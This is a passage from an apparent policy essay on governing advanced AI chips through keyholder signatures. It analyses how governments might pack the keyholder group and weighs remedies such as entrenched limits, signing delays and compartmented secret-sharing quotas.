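A better reason for flexibility is that other states may want to join later. Aarne and Petrie expect that smaller states will cooperate only if they have some stake in the decisions. Belfield warns that a treaty on advanced chips could be criticized, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for unfairly dividing states into those that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. A permanent list of keyholders would add to that grievance. States with their own chip industries could also respond by gradually making chips without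 the locks.

If incumbents alone decide the number of keyholders, they have an interest in keeping others out. The Delaware court's reasoning in *Blasius*, that agents cannot have the last word on their own authority, applies to keyholders as well as directors. Turkey's judicial council before 2010 was hard for a government to pack, partly because senior judges largely chose one another, but critics objected to this self-selection.

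The holders should have a say over enlargement, but not the only one. Enlargement could, for example, require both the consent of most holders and the approval of the states or legislatures they answer to. Neither side could then change the number of holders alone, though either could block a reasonable change.

### What each remedy stops

The comparison below is mostly inference, because nobody has tried these remedies on a compute scheme.

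| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| n and m in one entrenched text | Changing either number by an easier procedure | A coalition large enough to amend the text | New members wait longer |
| Consent of existing holders | Enlargement by outsiders or a minority of holders | Collusion among holders | Incumbents can exclude others |
| Delayed effect | Adding holders to win a pending decision | A government that can wait | Urgent changes take too long |
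| Same independent selection for new seats | Filling every new seat with allies | Gradual loss of protection under a fixed threshold | Selection is slower |
| Separate quotas for each class of holder | Enlarging one class to outvote the others | Enlarging the other classes | Every class gains a veto |

An entrenched text works only if the chips follow it. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules that would limit what later rules may contain, and they think most would be hard to write. For instance, a program cannot easily recognise a rule that disadvantages one country. A limit on the number of keys should be much easier to write, since a program can count the names on a list. The limit would have to sit in a part of the device that no update can alter, while the names stayed replaceable.

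If enlargement needs the holders' consent, it should need more signatures than ordinary decisions. If both take five of nine signatures and three holders are government allies, the government only has to persuade two of the six independent holders once, to approve adding two more allies. If the threshold stays at five, it never has to persuade anyone again. If enlargement takes seven signatures, the government must persuade four independent holders. Requiring all nine would give each ally a veto over useful changes and let any holder demand favours in return for signing.

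A delay before a new holder's key takes effect would be fairly easy to build. Aarne and Petrie's chips already have a clock to check when software expires, and they could use the same clock to ignore the new key until a set date. Belfield writes that frontier models take months to train and that companies plan the runs well in advance. A delay of a few weeks might therefore achieve little, but a delay of a year would stop a government from adding holders to approve a run it had already proposed. Like-for-like replacements of lost keys could be exempt.

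Selecting new holders through the same independent process helps most under majority rule. If the government has three allies among nine holders, and two of four new holders also turn out to be allies, it has five of thirteen. That is two short of a majority but enough to meet a fixed threshold of five.

Another approach is to limit what the votes can decide. Aarne and Petrie describe a baseline set of rules that would always allow small computations, even if a chip's newer rules had expired. They compare it to a bill of rights. With this baseline, states might be more willing to accept votes they could lose. But it would be very hard to build into early versions. It would also only limit what a packed group could forbid, so the group could still approve a dangerous training run.

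### Quotas for each class of holder

In compartmented secret sharing, the designer divides the holders into classes and sets a quota for each. A group can recover the secret only if it has at least tᵢ members from every class i and at least t members overall. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) gives the example of requiring at least one participant from each class and four in total. *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits compartmented secret sharing to the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons.

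Suppose the nine holders are three allied governments, three auditors and three scientists. A licence needs five signatures, including at least one from each class. The governments need two outside signatures, as they did without quotas. But even if two more allied governments join, or a hundred, they still need an auditor and a scientist to sign.

More generally, let n₁ be the number of allied governments and Q the total of the other classes' quotas. The number of outside signatures that the governments need is the larger of

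Q and t − n₁.

Adding governments reduces t − n₁ but does not change Q, so it is harmless if Q is already at least t − n₁. The table shows the number of outside signatures needed under four rules.

| Rule for a licence | With three governments | With five governments |
|---|---|---|
| Five signatures, no quotas | 2 | 0 |
| Five signatures, at least one from each class | 2 | 2 |
| Six signatures, at least one from each class | 3 | 2 |
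| Five signatures: at least one government, two auditors and two scientists | 4 | 4 |

Enlargement does some damage under the rule of six, but it cannot bring the number below two. It does no damage under the other two rules with quotas. So the number of holders does not always need as much protection as the holders themselves. A veto works the same way because it amounts to a class with one member and a quota of one. This is why the permanent members' vetoes survived the enlargement of the Security Council.

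The mathematics is simple when the quotas add up to the overall threshold, as in the last row. A dealer can split the secret 20 into 4 for the governments, 7 for the auditors and 9 for the scientists, then divide each number into shares among the members of that class. A new government receives a share of the 4, which doesn't help it find the 7 or the 9.

However, the auditor and scientist classes now need stronger protection. Under the rule of five signatures with one from each class, the government's side could sign alone after adding one allied auditor and one allied scientist, the same number of additions it would need without quotas. The government could also try to have an ally classified as an auditor. The quotas, the class definitions and the number of auditors and scientists therefore all need protecting, while governments could join more freely.

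Quotas are also unsuitable for orders to shut down. If every order needs a government's signature and all the governments are allies, they can block a shutdown without adding any holders. Without quotas, the six independent holders could order it themselves. Quotas suit chips that stop when a licence expires, because any class can then cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. But each class can stop harmless work in the same way. Sastry and colleagues warn that well-meant vetoes can block progress even towards the goals they were meant to serve. If the quota is two of three auditors, losing two of their keys would halt all licensing.

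*Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes another version, in which each class holds one share of the secret and divides it among its members. A set number of classes must combine their shares to recover the secret. A bloc of small states, for example, could admit new members without gaining a second share. Someone who packed the bloc would capture only its one share, so the number of members in a bloc needs less protection than the number of blocs.

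Quotas protect a secret only as well as the system enforces them. When a compartmented scheme was published earlier in 2026, its designers claimed that no unauthorised group could learn anything about the secret. Ding and colleagues proved that any group large enough to meet the overall threshold could recover it, whichever classes its members came from. Five allied governments could therefore have recovered the secret without the auditors and scientists.

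Enlarging a class can make this flaw much worse. Ding and colleagues also showed that once a class has as many members as the overall threshold, any group as large as that class's own quota can recover the secret. With five governments, a threshold of five and a quota of one, a single holder from any class could recover it alone. The designers had overlooked what outsiders could work out from the numbers the scheme publishes.

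A chip that checks a list of keys can avoid this risk. It could count the valid signatures from each class separately, without dividing any secret. The list would also show how many holders each class had.
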